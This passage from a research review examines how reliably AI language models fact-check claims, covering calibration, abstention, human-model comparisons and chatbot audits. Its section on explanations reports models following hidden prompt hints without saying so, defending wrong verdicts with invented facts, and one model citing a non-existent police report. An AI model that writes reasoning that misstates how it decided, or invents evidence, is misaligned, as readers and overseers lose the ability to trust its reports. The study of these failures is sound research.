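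calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, accuracy_b is the share of them that are right, and confidence_b is their average stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and 70 are right. They all fall in one bin, so the error is

(100 / 100) × |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20,

or 20 points.

Now suppose the model gives another 100 verdicts at 60% confidence, and 75 of these are right. This bin is underconfident by 15 points, and the error over all 200 verdicts is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.175. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. In this example, overconfidence is only 75% − 72.5% = 2.5 points because the two gaps nearly cancel. A study should therefore report both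 numbers.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that neither number measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The program that always prints "refuted, 66% confident" has a calibration error of zero, but an editor could not use its confidence to decide which answers to recheck. AUROC measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

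### How confident models are when they check claims

Models that judge claims from memory are often badly overconfident. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured a calibration error of 23.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact's biomedical claims and 39.4 points for GPT-4o mini on HOVER. A model that stated 95% confidence on every HOVER claim would have the same error as GPT-4o mini if it were right only about 56% of the time, and guessing is right about 50% of the time.

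The researchers replaced the stated figure with a score built from two signals. The first is the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false" as its next word. The second is whether its explanations stay consistent when the prompt tells it to assume first that the claim is true and then that it is false. For example, a well-informed model told to assume that Sydney is the capital of Australia still writes that the capital is Canberra. The combined score lowered the two errors to 12.9 and 20.8 points. Part of that gain may come simply from the scores being lower, which would help any model that was overconfident to begin with. A model that gives "true" a probability of 0.7 and "false" 0.3 gets only 0.4 on the first signal.

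Models' confidence is least useful on hard questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five large Chinese models from 2026 on 200 questions from each biomedical question set. The models gave an answer and their confidence in it without consulting any documents. The table shows results for one of the two standard sets and for MedXpertQA, a specialist set.

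| Model | Standard set: accuracy | AUROC | Specialist set: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.87 | 57.5% | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.84 | 45.0% | 0.54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.82 | 31.0% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.54 | 41.0% | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.46 | 30.5% | 0.49 |

On the specialist questions, every model's confidence except Qwen's was about as good as chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek was more confident when it was wrong, although its score of 0.41 is only about two standard errors below chance. Its 0.54 on the standard set is weak evidence because it made only eight mistakes there. These are exam-style questions, not fact-checks, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern, with overconfidence growing as the questions got harder.

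Among studies that record models' stated confidence on real claims, Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* (July 2026) tests the newest models. Lenz runs a fact-checking platform, so it has some interest in showing that a single model is not enough. It asked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5 to rate claims that users had submitted since May 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5 on 142 claims. The models could search the web, and for each claim they chose one of five labels from "True" to "False" and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They gave 76% of their answers a 9 or a 10, yet all five agreed on only 37% of the 997 claims they all answered.

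The study measures agreement instead of accuracy because nobody has established the correct verdicts. But if only one label per claim is right, at least one model was wrong whenever four agreed, at least two whenever three agreed, and at least three whenever no label had a majority. On that assumption, at least 1,130 of the 4,985 answers (23%) were wrong. The average confidence was 9.0, so if a 9 means 90%, the models were overconfident by at least 12 points. Many of these errors would hardly matter to a reader, because the labels were only one step apart, such as "True" and "Mostly True", on 400 of the 632 disputed claims.

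Confidence was more informative when Lenz Research looked at all five models together. On the 451 claims where every model rated its confidence 9 or 10, the labels differed by two or more steps only 3% of the time. On the 149 claims where at least one model gave a 6 or lower, the labels differed that much 54% of the time. A user who asked several models could therefore treat one low score as a warning. Models that agree can still be wrong, though, since those that read the same web pages can share a mistake.

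Confidence scores are not comparable between models. Gemini gave a 10 on 69% of claims, while Fable 5 did so on 18%. Gemini also gave a 1 on 24 claims and no other score below 8, and all 24 answers were a plain "True" or "False". Those 1s may stand for 100%, in which case Gemini's most confident answers look like its least confident ones.

### Answering only above a threshold

In selective fact-checking, a system gives a verdict only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaves the other claims to people. Coverage is the share of claims it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a system checks 100 claims. It is 95% confident on 40 of them and gets 38 right, 80% confident on 30 and gets 24 right, and 60% confident on 30 and gets 15 right.

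| Rule | Answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 77 | 23 | 77% |
| Answer at 80% or more | 70 | 62 | 8 | 89% |
| Answer at 95% or more | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% avoids six wrong verdicts but loses 24 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does and how much time the staff have. If confidence does not distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, a higher threshold only reduces the number of answers.

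Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a system of this kind in July. A GPT-5.4 agent works for up to eight rounds, using web search, two scholarly search engines and a tool that runs code. It then returns "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain", a confidence between 0 and 1, and a grade for its sources, from direct computation down to the model's own memory. There is no numerical threshold, because the model itself decides when the evidence is too weak. The test had 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false, from eight fields such as medicine, history and mathematics. Yang compared the agent with the same model in three simpler set-ups, and the percentages he reports correspond to these counts:

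| Set-up | Answered | Right | Wrong | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 95 | 92 | 3 | 2.2 |
| No tools, step-by-step reasoning | 95 | 92 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Web search | 95 | 93 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Agent that can abstain | 89 | 87 | 2 | 5.1 |

The agent was right on 97.8% of the claims it answered, but plain web search made the same number of mistakes and answered six more claims correctly, so abstaining brought no measurable benefit here. Five of the six abstentions rested on ordinary web pages, which Yang sees as a sign of caution. However, the agent put most of its answers in that category too, and it graded the sources itself.

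The agent's poor calibration may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Yang counted each "uncertain" as a wrong answer at whatever confidence the model attached to it. If the model was 80% confident that the evidence was inconclusive, this counted as 80% confidence in a wrong verdict. Six such answers could add about five points to the calibration error.

The test's main weakness is that the claims were too easy. A model that gets 97% right from memory makes almost no errors that abstention could prevent. Still, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfectly calibrated on these claims, which shows that overconfidence is not universal.

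### Small models that answer and large models that hedge

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on a much larger scale. It used 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 fact-checking organisations had rated plainly true (2,033) or false (2,967). Nine models answered without web search: three sizes of Llama 2, two Mistral models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Three of the four prompts imitated ordinary users, for example by adding "Is this true?" in the language of the claim. The fourth told the model to act as a professional fact-checker. Two people sorted each free-text reply into "True", "False" or "Other".

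The paper's subtitle refers to a "confidence paradox", but the paper measures confidence as the share of claims on which a model gave a definite verdict, without asking the models how sure they were. By this measure, Llama 2 7B was more confident than GPT-4o. It gave definite verdicts on up to 88% of claims, and about 60% of those verdicts were right. GPT-4o gave definite verdicts on fewer than 40% of claims, and up to 89% of them were right. The reasoning model o1-preview, which was tested only with the fact-checker prompt, gave definite verdicts on 72% of claims, and 84% of them were right.

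| Out of 100 claims, roughly | Right | Wrong | No definite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 35 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 4 | 60 |
| o1-preview | 60 | 12 | 28 |

By this rough count, o1-preview gives 24 more right verdicts than GPT-4o and eight more wrong ones. o1-preview is the better choice if a wrong verdict does less than three times as much harm as a right verdict does good. It also cost about forty times as much, $88.75 per thousand claims compared with $2.22.

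Qazi and colleagues compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate themselves and more competent people underestimate themselves. The small models were clearly overconfident, since about 40% of their definite verdicts were wrong. It is less certain that GPT-4o was underconfident. The sorting rules put "probably false" under "Other", so a correct but hedged answer counted as no verdict. A model without web access also has good reason to hedge about a local news story. To show underconfidence, researchers would have to make the model give a verdict on each claim where it had withheld one, and find that most of those verdicts were right.

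Both kinds of model decided less often on unfamiliar material. On Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave definite verdicts on 27% and was right on 81% of those, while Llama 2 7B gave definite verdicts on 82% and was right on 63% of those. For claims about poorer countries, the share of definite verdicts fell by 22% to 28% for most of the larger models but only about 12% for the two smallest Llamas. On a separate set of 2,112 claims published after the models' training data ended, accuracy fell but the overall pattern held. All nine models date from 2023 and 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison with models from 2026.

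### Abstaining when the evidence is enough

Whether a model should abstain depends on the documents it has read. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call documents sufficient if they contain everything needed for a definite answer. For the Acme claim, passages stating that Mira founded the company and was born in Alder are insufficient without another that places Alder in France. Documents that contradict each other are also insufficient if there is no way to settle the conflict. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort cases by this definition, with 93% accuracy on 115 hand-labelled examples. They then compared models on three sets of questions.

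| Models (2024) | Sufficient documents | Insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|
| Larger: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Usually right | Often wrong instead of abstaining, Claude less so |
| Smaller: Mistral 3, Gemma 2 | Often wrong, or abstain needlessly | Gemma often wrong instead of abstaining |

All three larger models abstained less often when given documents. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. The small system that Pavlíček and colleagues built behaved similarly when it searched all of Wikipedia.

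The larger models were also right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient documents, partly from memory and partly by luck on yes-or-no questions. Making a system abstain whenever the documents fall short would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple formula to predict errors from the model's own confidence and the sufficiency label. It raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10 points at many levels of coverage, but did not help Gemma on one dataset. Training models to answer "I don't know" worked less reliably, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

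Model size alone does not explain how often models abstain, since the larger judges that Pavlíček and colleagues tested abstained more than a small one. Their prompts offered "not enough evidence" as a verdict, which may make models more likely to abstain than they are in ordinary question answering.

### How much the prompt changes

*Beyond Verdicts* shows how much instructions alone can change a recent model's verdicts. Each of its 84 false health claims misrepresents a real study. The models received the study's full text with either a short prompt or a detailed one that explained how to check a claim. In a third condition, they answered from memory. The table shows the percentage of verdicts, averaged over three runs.

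| Model and condition | "Incorrect" (the right verdict) | "Correct" | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short prompt | 32.5 | 20.6 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5, detailed prompt | 74.6 | 15.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5, from memory | 84.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 19.8 | 32.1 | 45.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 44.6 | 38.6 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 76.6 | 12.7 | 9.5 |

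GPT-5 seems overcautious with the short prompt but decisive and mostly right with the detailed one. Claude also abstained less with the detailed prompt, but it accepted more false claims. Both models did best when they were not given the study, perhaps because they remembered the published fact-checks. Because every claim in the test is false, the results cannot show whether the detailed prompt improved the models' judgement or just made them more likely to answer "incorrect".

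With the detailed prompt, Claude also gave the same verdict in all three runs on every claim. Some methods treat such consistency as a sign of confidence, but here more than half of the repeated verdicts were wrong or were abstentions. The experiment's low randomness setting makes repetition likely anyway.

A cautious prompt can make small models less cautious. The fact-checker prompt in *Scaling Truth* told models to answer "True" or "False" only "when absolutely certain". The Llama and Mistral models gave definite verdicts considerably more often with this prompt than with the casual ones, while the GPT models barely changed. Measurements of over- or underconfidence therefore apply to a model with a particular prompt, and a newsroom would have to repeat them after rewriting its instructions.

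### Whether the explanation shows how the model decided

Most systems also write an explanation, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that such text can persuade readers even when it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the process that produced the answer. The explanation in the Labor Day case was obviously unfaithful, because the judge's reasoning pointed to one verdict and its verdict field contained another. Usually the two agree, and researchers need an experiment to find out whether the reasoning affected the verdict.

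Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after researchers reverse a key step, that step probably didn't affect it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt, and models often followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning. The review also cites evidence that models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to solve the problem. A chain like the Acme one may therefore produce more faithful explanations than a claim that the model recognises at once. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) reports that even ordinary yes-or-no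 questions can lead models to write justifications that contradict each other.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested how a fixed verdict affects a model's justification, using AVeriTeC claims with their reference evidence. The model, LLaDA-8B, can fill in words in any order instead of left to right, so Devasier could fix one part of the answer and let the model complete the rest. Without this intervention, the model settled on a verdict in the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. When Devasier fixed a wrong verdict, the model wrote a justification that contradicted it in 44% of cases. In the other 56%, it defended the wrong verdict, mostly with faulty logic (37%) or invented facts (13%).

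The justifications did affect the verdicts, however. Devasier then fixed these flawed justifications in place, hid any words that gave away the verdict, and had the model fill in the verdict. It got 57.3% right, compared with 97.1% when it had the annotators' justifications. One true claim was that the Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but gave no date, the model's justification gave a wrong date in September, and the model rejected the claim. These results come from one small model of an unusual design, with justifications only about 48 tokens long, so the percentages may not apply to a system that reasons at length before answering.

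An unfaithful explanation, one that misdescribes how the model reached its verdict, still justifies the verdict if each step follows from a source that the reader can open. Most of GPT-5's reasoning in *Beyond Verdicts* was acceptable in this sense, even where it differed from the experts'. However, one of the researchers did the final check on grounding and knew which model had written each explanation.

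Faithfulness matters more to an editor who wants to predict a system's next mistake. Even fifty sound explanations show how the system weighs its sources only if they describe what it actually does. Readers may trust explanations without knowing whether they are faithful. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), people who checked data-driven articles with AI tools trusted the AI more when they could see its reasoning. That trust is reasonable if they check the steps, as one participant did by reading the AI's Python code, but not if they only find the steps well written.

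An editor can test a system by removing the decisive source and running the check again. Without the passage that places Alder in France, the verdict should change from "supported" to "not enough evidence". *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) used a version of this test on systems that review suspicious bank transactions. A system that only searched for evidence and explained its decision scored 0.57 out of 1 for adjusting its explanation when a critical piece of evidence was removed. Adding a step that checked what would have changed the decision raised the score to 0.76.

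## Models compared with people and working alongside them

An editor deciding how far to rely on a model also needs to know how often people judge the same claims correctly. Whether an accuracy of 75% is poor or impressive depends on whether people reach 95% or 65%. Several studies have tested people and models on the same claims, and others have measured whether people judge claims better with a model's help.

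### People, GPT-4o and a search engine

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CANDY*, collected 20,435 Chinese claims from March 2017 to October 2024, about half of them false, mainly from official rumour-refuting sites and state media. They then had 48 people judge 140 of the claims, with 12 people at each of four educational levels, from elementary school to master's students. They split each level into four groups of three. One group worked without help, one could use the search engine Baidu, one could ask GPT-4o, and one could ask a version of GPT-4o that searched the web. Half of the claims came from before GPT-4o's training data ended in November 2023, and half from after.

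The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The ranges run from the weakest to the strongest of the four educational levels.

| Who judged | Older claims, range | Older claims, average | Newer claims, range | Newer claims, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58.3–73.0 | 67.2 | 61.7–72.7 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | – | 78 | – | 71 |
| People with Baidu | 68.7–85.7 | 78.3 | 72.3–82.0 | 77.5 |
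| People with GPT-4o | 79.3–85.0 | 82.8 | 74.3–82.7 | 78.4 |
| People with GPT-4o and web search | 81.0–87.7 | 84.5 | 76.7–86.7 | 81.9 |

GPT-4o did better than every unaided group on the older claims. On the newer claims, it did slightly worse than the undergraduates and master's students, and people at all four education levels did better than GPT-4o when Baidu was their only aid.

Guo and colleagues write that help from GPT-4o consistently beat web search. It did so in six of the eight comparisons, but its average advantage was 4.5 points on older claims and less than one point on newer ones. Much of this advantage probably came from GPT-4o's memory of old news, which is of little use for checking new claims.

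People who could use both GPT-4o and web search did best, averaging 81.9% on the newer claims. But the study has no result for GPT-4o searching the web by itself, so it is unclear whether the people added anything to that combination. Without search, master's students who could ask GPT-4o scored 7 points above the model on older claims and almost 12 on newer ones, so they must have corrected more of its errors than they introduced. The elementary-school group scored within about three points of the model on both sets, as one would expect if they mostly accepted its answers.

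These figures are rough, though, because each group had only three people. Even if everyone in a group were equally able, its score would have a standard error of about three points, so most of the smaller gaps in the table could be chance. The paper does not describe any participants as fact-checkers. It states that GPT-4o made people more efficient, but the table of results contains only accuracy.

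Guo and colleagues also tested 16 language models and three reasoning models on the whole collection. Accuracy was 6.9 points lower on average for claims from after a model's training data ended. GPT-4o did best on these newer claims, at 76.2%, compared with 86.2% on older ones.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o's calibration error was 7.2 points, while the other models ranged from 6.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 27.1 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's error to 5.3 points but raised the error of 12 of the 16 models, including all five with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues call this overconfidence, which is plausible, but calibration error alone cannot confirm it.

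The researchers compared 22,000 explanations that 11 models gave for their verdicts with the published evidence. They found flaws in 4,891, of which 91% came with a wrong verdict. The most common flaw was invented evidence. Asked about a rumour that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute, one model cited a police report and confirmation from the local government, although the police had found that no such case existed. A flawed explanation is therefore a good sign that the verdict is wrong, but only readers who can spot the flaw can use it. GPT-4o invented less when the researchers rephrased claims it had got wrong as questions.

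### When everyone has the evidence

*CANDY* mixes two abilities, since some people had to find evidence and others did not. *Piecing It All Together* (Wang, Rangapur and colleagues, 2024) gave everyone the evidence. Its dataset, MMCV, has 16,439 claims that take one to four steps to check, using text, pictures and tables. One claim is about a racing driver, and checking it requires connecting a photograph of the driver signing autographs with a table of points from a 2001 race. Language models wrote most of the claims from existing questions and answers, and people rated and corrected them.

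Four researchers who work on automated fact-checking judged 200 of the claims, 50 of each length. The table compares their average macro F1 with that of GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models when prompted to reason in steps. The last column uses the best of three such prompts for each length, which slightly favors the model.

| Steps | People, average | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4o, best reasoning prompt |
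|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| 2 | 87.9 | 60.5 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 80.2 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| 4 | 82.8 | 61.4 | 75.7 |

People did about as well on four-step claims as on one-step claims, while GPT-4o got worse. Wang and colleagues report that people did 23.3% better than the best model on three-step claims and 27.3% better on four-step claims. These relative figures compare the best of the four people with the best model run without a reasoning prompt. On average, people scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o with a reasoning prompt on three-step claims and 7 points higher on four-step claims.

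People also got about one in five of the one-step claims wrong, even when they had the evidence. Some of those claims may have been badly worded or mislabelled. Either way, 100% is not a realistic target on this dataset, and the gap between GPT-4o and a careful person in 2024 was smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

### How often experts are wrong

People who have to find the evidence themselves can do much worse, even in their own field. *DeepFact*, from March 2026, tested this on research reports written by AI systems. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health, education and control theory, each with at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper on the subject. The specialists proposed research questions, received a report on each, and chose the three reports they felt surest about. They judged 40 statements from each of the three.

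About a quarter of the statements were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. They made most of these by planting an error in a genuine sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or crediting a finding to the wrong paper. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The specialists got 60.8% of the 143 test statements right. A program that always answered "unsupported" would have got 84%, because 120 of the statements contained a planted error. The specialists could not know that, and only 27% of the ordinary statements turned out to be unsupported, so anyone who expected most statements to be true would score badly. The share of planted errors the specialists missed is a better measure. They got 56 test statements wrong, and at most 23 of those were correct statements they rejected, so they missed between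 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors (28% to 47%).

In the next stage, an AI agent checked the same statements. When its verdict differed from the recorded one, the specialist read the agent's evidence and decided whether to change the recorded verdict. Accuracy on the test statements rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9% over three such rounds, each with a stronger agent.

In the first round, the specialists got 56 statements wrong before they saw the agent's advice. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1, was right about 40 of these, and the specialists accepted 32 of its corrections. It was wrong about 23 statements that they had got right, but they followed it on only four. Together they scored about 80%, compared with 61% for the specialists alone and 73% for the agent alone. They corrected none of the 16 statements that both had got wrong.

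Some of this gain would probably have come from any competent second opinion. When other agents did the auditing instead of the specialists, the verdicts were again more accurate after the audit than before it. The specialists also got several attempts at the same statements, which may have helped a little.

The audits took less expert time than the first pass, which used 65.5% of the time spent on the test portion. Checking a model's objections apparently takes much less time than checking every claim from the beginning. Building the whole benchmark of 944 statements took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per statement.

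These results also cast doubt on the labels in other benchmarks. On SciFact, the *DeepFact* agent agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time. After examining the disagreements, the researchers raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%, so about two-thirds of its apparent errors came from the labels or from ambiguous claims. On another benchmark, the estimate rose from 82.0% to 93.0%. Both corrected figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers looked only at disagreements and would have missed cases where the label and the agent were wrong in the same way.

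Professional fact-checkers are a better benchmark for models than a lone specialist, because a colleague reviews their work before publication. They too differ on exact ratings, as the comparison of PolitiFact with Snopes showed, but they seldom contradict each other. So a model that calls a true claim false makes a mistake that professionals rarely make.

None of these studies timed professional fact-checkers and models on the same new claims. Such a test would need claims with no published fact-checks, and it would have to let the professionals make phone calls.

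### Showing a model's verdict to readers

The specialists in *DeepFact* were paid for accuracy and read the agent's evidence, whereas ordinary readers see a fact-check under a headline and move on. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024) tested the second situation with 2,159 people in the United States.

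All participants saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks written by people, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT (with GPT-3.5), and some could click a button to see ChatGPT's fact-checks.

ChatGPT, which had no access to the web, was much better at judging false headlines than true ones. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses the data and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong.

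The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones.

| What people saw | Change in discernment, belief | Change in discernment, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Checks written by people | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |
| ChatGPT's checks, always shown | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| ChatGPT's checks, on request | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |

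Only the gains from the human checks were statistically significant, and they came mainly from greater belief in true headlines. ChatGPT's checks did harm in two specific cases. People became 12.8 points less likely to believe true headlines that it had called false, and 9.1 points more likely to believe false headlines that it was unsure about. Those cases cover a fifth of the true headlines and a tenth of the false ones, so their combined effect on discernment is

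0.20 × (−12.75) − 0.10 × 9.12 = −3.5 points,

which is most of the 4.5-point fall. Six headlines out of 40 therefore did most of the damage.

Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who opened one were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. This does not show that the checks caused the belief, because people may have opened them for headlines they already found plausible.

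### Why help worked in some studies and failed in others

People got better advice in *CANDY* than in the headline experiment. GPT-4o was right on 71% to 78% of the claims, more often than most of the people it helped, whereas ChatGPT had a useful answer for only three of the 20 true headlines. People in *CANDY* also had a different task. They were trying to check claims and could question the model, while those in the headline experiment read a fixed text and said what they believed.

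In the more recent *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans rate their trust in recent political headlines on a five-point scale, discuss each one with a GPT-5.1 chatbot that could search the web, and rate it again. The researchers restricted some chatbots to left-leaning news sources and others to right-leaning ones, but this had only a small effect on how much people followed them. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the kind of headline and the experiment.

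| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, true headlines | Change in trust, false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | −0.78 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | +0.45 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | −0.49 |

These averages come from the first of two experiments. A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it as much as a correct verdict raised it. In the second experiment, where people picked their own chatbot, the pattern was similar, except that a verdict of "unverifiable" slightly raised trust in true headlines.

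He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbot helped when ChatGPT's checks had not: it could search and had instructions for fact-checking, the headlines were all recent, and people could talk to it. Its accuracy matters most in practice, but it may not be the whole explanation. Suppose that people had reacted to ChatGPT's 40 verdicts as strongly as they reacted to the chatbot's. Trust in true headlines would have changed by

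0.15 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96 − 0.65 × 0.63 = −0.46,

and trust in false headlines by

−0.90 × 0.78 − 0.10 × 0.49 = −0.75.

People would have become more suspicious of everything, but they would still have told true from false slightly better. In the actual headline experiment, belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT got right did not change significantly. So people seem to have given less weight to a short text from a chatbot, even when it was right, than to a conversation with a chatbot that cited sources. This calculation is rough because the two experiments used different scales and headlines.

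The newer result also has weaknesses. Everyone used a chatbot, so there was no control group to show how much ratings shift when people simply rate a headline twice. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbot had instructions to cite such sites where possible. It could often have read the published verdict, as the models probably did in the PolitiFact replication, and it might do worse on a claim nobody has checked yet.

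The form of the help also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, a few retrieved passages, or a model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. They were faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as accurate. They were also fast with the explanations, but they relied on the model too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long. A newsroom tool should probably show the passage before the model's verdict. *Beyond AI advice* recommends that the person and the model judge separately and that their judgements be combined afterwards. This resembles the first round of *DeepFact*, where the specialists gave their verdicts before seeing the agent's.

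### What fact-checkers hand over to models

Professional fact-checkers mostly use models for the steps before the verdict. Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) is based on a survey that 141 organisations in 71 countries answered in February 2026. Of these, 137 answered the question about AI tools, and the table gives the share of them that used the tools for each purpose in 2025.

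| Use of AI tools | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Research or gathering information | 77.4% |
| Translation | 55.5% |
| Producing images, video or audio | 37.2% |
| Writing or editing | 30.7% |
| None | 5.1% |

The share using no AI had been 20% a year earlier. These figures include occasional use, since only 53.3% of organisations used AI tools in their normal work and another 27.7% had only tried them. The survey did not list judging claims as a separate use, so its results don't include how many organisations let a model suggest a verdict. Over the next three years, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role, and the share expecting it to take the lead fell from 12.9% to 5.8%. More than a third named poor support for languages other than English as an obstacle, and 44.5% named a lack of reliable tools.

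Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, interviewed 29 professionals from 28 organisations that together work in 41 countries. Some only asked a chatbot questions, while others had built their own systems or chatbots for the public. They kept people in charge of the work and complained of invented facts, answers that varied between attempts, and sources they could not trace. In a July article, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) report that fact-checkers similarly see AI systems that write notes for social media posts as support for professional checks, not as a replacement.

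Writing up the finished check may be an exception, because it takes a lot of time and comes after the verdict. But *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025), which drew on work with leading fact-checking organisations, found that professionals generally did not trust AI to do this step without them.

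## Chatbots observed in public use

Professional fact-checkers mostly decide the verdict themselves, but members of the public now ask chatbots for one directly. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), about 10% of Americans turn to chatbots for news at least sometimes. Several organisations have asked commercial chatbots questions and graded the answers. They learn less about the causes of errors than researchers who supply the evidence themselves, but they test finished products, sometimes on claims only hours old.

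### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from autumn 2026, is the first in a planned series of reports. For ten weeks, its fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. The 22 questions ranged from simple factual ones to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team wrote a benchmark answer to each and marked the replies by hand on five criteria:

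- factuality: the claims are accurate and match the evidence;
- transparency: the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty;
- timeliness: the information is current;
- consistency: the answer stays the same from day to day and when the wording changes;
- civic responsibility: the answer is balanced and does not amplify misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics. But some presented an old policy or figure as current, which can mislead people about their rights or benefits. Several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between its four nations. For example, many patients in England pay for prescriptions, while those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland do not. The chatbots also varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources, and one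 stopped answering coherently.

Checking a chatbot's answer against a single source could miss that the answer is outdated or leaves out some nations. An official page about England can support an answer that is wrong for Wales, and an old page can support an outdated figure. To notice this, a system has to compare the page with others or check its date, which is a simple form of evidence synthesis.

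Repeating the questions daily shows when a chatbot's answers are inconsistent. Most audits can't detect this because they include each question only once. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on 60 of 70 days, a single test has a six in seven chance of finding it correct, and would then give no sign that one user in seven gets a wrong answer.

### False claims before and after a fact-check

In August 2026, Full Fact published a separate analysis of claims that its reporters had debunked. From February, the reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models shortly before their article came out and again afterwards.

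In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. The table shows how many of the 33 pre-publication errors involved each model, and one error can involve several models.

| Model | Errors before publication, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

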